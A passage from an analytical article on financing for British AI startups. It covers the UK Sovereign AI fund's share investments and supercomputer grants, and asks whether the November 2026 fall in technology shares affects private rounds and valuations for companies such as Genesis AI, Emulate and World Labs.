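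The fund buys shares rather than giving grants. *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*, a commentary by the law firm Travers Smith, explains that the fund invests on commercial terms alongside private investors, so taxpayers should share in any gains. But the fund also wants to keep promising companies in Britain and will pay the legal costs of foreign startups that become British ones. Its investment in Ineffable is therefore weak evidence that $5.1 billion was a good price. Private investors put up at least about 97% of the money, and two American firms led the round, according to Muvija M of Reuters.

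The government also offers computing time. In April, six startups, including Odyssey, received access to public supercomputers, and the fund obtained the right to be offered shares first in some of their later rounds. University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* gives the maximum award on its machine as one million GPU-hours. At $3 an hour, that is worth $3 million, enough to cover less than a third of the training run estimated earlier for a model with 10 billion parameters and a million hours of video.

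Emulate could be a natural candidate for this support because it is a British company founded by researchers from a London laboratory, but no public report links it to the fund. Help with visas might be more useful to Emulate than the money, since the whole £500 million fund is roughly the size of the round the company is trying to raise.

### Did the fall in AI shares affect private companies?

The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026 and closed about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. Reuters attributed the fall partly to worries about how companies would finance their AI spending and what they would earn from it.

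Less than two weeks later, Genesis AI announced its $500 million. *Genesis AI raises $500m at a $3.5bn valuation for its Eno robot* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company will use the money to build more robots, deploy them in factories and warehouses, and collect more training data. The valuation seems not to have fallen since July, when The Next Web's *Genesis AI is in talks to raise about $500m* reported $3 billion. That matches the final $3.5 billion if the earlier figure excluded the new money. Embo announced its round on 23 November, and Discovery Loop announced its $1.2 billion on 2 December.

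Large private rounds continued, but Genesis had been negotiating since the summer, and the other two may also have agreed their terms before 5 November. Embo has not disclosed a valuation, so outsiders can't tell whether it had to accept a lower one. Companies also rarely announce the rounds they abandon, so early December is too soon to conclude that private prices are unaffected.

If share prices stay low, buyers' offers for private companies will probably be worth less. AMD is paying for World Labs in its own shares. If the agreement fixes the number of shares and their price falls by a quarter, the value of the deal drops from $8.2 billion to about $6.2 billion, and investors in similar startups have to expect less from a sale.

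Emulate's reported terms date from before the fall, so its investors may have asked for a lower price. A 12% cut, in line with the Nasdaq's decline, would reduce the pre-money valuation from $3 billion to $2.64 billion and give investors 21% of the company for their $700 million instead of 18.9%. The founders could accept that without much harm to their plans, but raising much less money would limit the models they could train.
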